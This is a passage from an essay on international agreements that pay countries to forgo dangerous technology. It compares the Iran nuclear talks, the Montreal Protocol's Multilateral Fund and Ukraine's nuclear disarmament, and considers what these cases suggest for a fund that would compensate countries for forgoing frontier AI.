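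Later offers did no better. In June, Iran insisted that any final deal include its right to enrich uranium, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. Days later, AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that under a preliminary agreement, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. In September, Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said Iran had refused a US offer to sell it uranium on terms like those of the Emirates, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Mike Waltz* (2026). President Trump had just rejected Iran's latest proposal, according to Ravid's *Trump says he rejected the latest Iranian proposal* (2026). In November, Iran was still refusing to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief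 Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

A dominant party in AI might repeat Witkoff's inference and treat a country's refusal of free access to its models as proof that the country wanted a dangerous system. Refusal is some evidence of that, but a country that merely distrusted the supplier would refuse too. Nozick does not treat an independent's refusal of protection as a sign of guilt.

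### Paying the extra cost of protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked much better. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Poorer countries had done little of the damage and wanted refrigerators too, so China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. China and India joined within two years.

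Suppose, with invented figures, that a refrigerator factory must spend $2 million on new equipment. The replacement chemical adds $0.4 million to its costs in the first year, and the new equipment saves $0.1 million of electricity. If the fund covers one year of operating costs, it pays

2 + 0.4 − 0.1 = $2.3 million.

This is close to what Nozick would pay the epileptic driver. The fund likewise subtracts savings, and it pays for a substitute rather than whatever price the factory's owner could get for consenting. Nozick would also consider whether the owner could afford the conversion. The fund doesn't, but it excludes rich countries and any share of a factory that a company from a rich country owns.

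The fund also does not pay to convert factories built after July 1995. Otherwise a company could have built a CFC plant just to be paid to close it, which is the kind of unproductive exchange Nozick condemned. An AI fund would need a similar cut-off date, but a fair one would be harder to choose because many countries have not yet had a chance to build.

Rich countries have contributed more than $4 billion since 1991, and they agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Larger awards included $150 million for China and $82 million for India to close their CFC production. An executive committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries decides how to spend the money. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other.

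Developing countries had given up almost all CFCs by 2010, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol controls. The one serious breach involved CFC-11, a banned chemical. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that its emissions had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

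Each side could respond if the other defaulted. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. A developing country that could not meet its targets because the money had not arrived could notify the other members, who then had to meet and decide what to do. They could not start proceedings against the country for missing its targets until they had met.

### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

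When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, the third-largest such arsenal in the world. Ukraine agreed to transfer them to Russia for dismantling and to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, and it received two very different kinds of compensation in return.

Reactor fuel was part of what Ukraine received for giving up nuclear warheads. In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that, in a first stage lasting ten months, Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the cost and helped pay for dismantling. Each side could see what the other had delivered before it went further. Russia supplied the fuel, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

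Ukraine's other compensation was a set of security promises. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it except in self-defence. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the United Nations Security Council if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about their commitments. The United States deliberately offered "assurances" rather than the "guarantees" it gives its military allies, so it did not promise to fight for Ukraine.

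Russia seized Crimea in 2014. When Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, the Russian foreign minister did not attend. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The Security Council could not act because Russia has a veto. The United States and Britain did not break their own promises, and they voluntarily sent Ukraine far more help than the memorandum required.

Ukraine kept its commitment to restraint throughout, largely because it could not reverse it. A country that closed its AI laboratories and lost its engineers would be in a similar position, though probably for less time.

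It is less certain that Ukraine gave up a working deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a great deal of money to take over and maintain the weapons, under pressure from both Russia and the West. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer still argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep them, because it could not otherwise defend itself against Russia and no other state would give it a meaningful guarantee. He was right about the guarantee, and a cautious government today would probably demand more than a signed promise from the state it feared most.

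### Why some of the promises were kept

The exchanges differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Ukraine's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone measure what was owed? | Hardly | Yes, project by project | The fuel, but not the security |
| Who controlled the payment? | Each supplier | Donors and recipients together | The promising states |
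| Was there a cheap substitute? | For electricity, but not for a deterrent | For most uses | For reactor fuel, but not for a deterrent |
| What could the recipient do about a default? | Leave with three months' notice | Seek relief from its targets | Ask for consultations |
| Did the paying states accept the same limit? | No | Yes, and sooner | No |

Three cases are too few to show which of these mattered most. Cheap substitutes may explain much of Montreal's success, because chemical companies could sell them and the richest countries had little reason to cheat. Low costs also made it easier to agree on a fund and share control of it. A similar fund could not have saved the security assurances to Ukraine, since no sum would have persuaded Russia to leave Crimea alone.

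Ukraine received its fuel without any joint committee, so shared control was not essential there. The parties exchanged warheads for uranium in stages, and they could count both the warheads and the tonnes of uranium. The 2015 agreement with Iran also specified precisely what each side owed, but the United States still left it. Iran could respond by enriching uranium again, but this did not restore the sanctions relief, and its opponents cited its larger stockpile as one reason for attacking it.

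The Montreal Protocol was the only one of these agreements in which the paying states also gave up what they paid others to give up. They stopped making most CFCs by 1996, well before developing countries had to, so India could not accuse them of keeping a dangerous technology for themselves. A dominant party that kept training frontier models while paying others to stop would not have this advantage.

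### How AI would differ

AI is easier to copy than anything these governments exchanged. Inspectors could count Ukraine's warheads, but a country that handed over a forbidden model could keep a copy on a few disks. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air, and no such test would reveal a hidden model. An agreement would therefore have to track chips and training runs. Belfield notes that each kind of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have fewer. Having fewer suppliers makes a ban easier to enforce, but it leaves a restrained country with fewer places to turn if one cuts it off.

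The value of AI also changes faster than the cost of converting a factory, which changes slowly enough for Montreal's donors to set a budget every three years. For AI, a fair payment might be out of date within months, so a fund would have to revise its payments often or tie them to something it could observe, such as the current price of access. Stockpiling would also help less with AI than with reactor fuel. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran kept 45.5 kg of fuel for its Tehran research reactor, which uses 5 to 7 kg a year, and suggests that past difficulty in obtaining fuel was one reason. An AI model stored for as long as that fuel would last would still run, but it would be seven or eight years behind newer models.

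A supplier can also cut off AI more quickly than reactor fuel. Power reactors typically run for a year or more between refuellings, so a country that loses its fuel supply has time to find another supplier or settle the dispute. When the American government cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers lost them the same day. Requiring long notice and holding model weights in trust could create a similar delay, but the supplier would then lose its quickest way of stopping misuse.

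A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could still suit a country that wants AI for its hospitals and tax office. The fund could cover the extra cost of access, and a committee with equal numbers from both sides could check the figures. But for a country that wants AI to deter a stronger neighbour, there may be no substitute that a committee could price.
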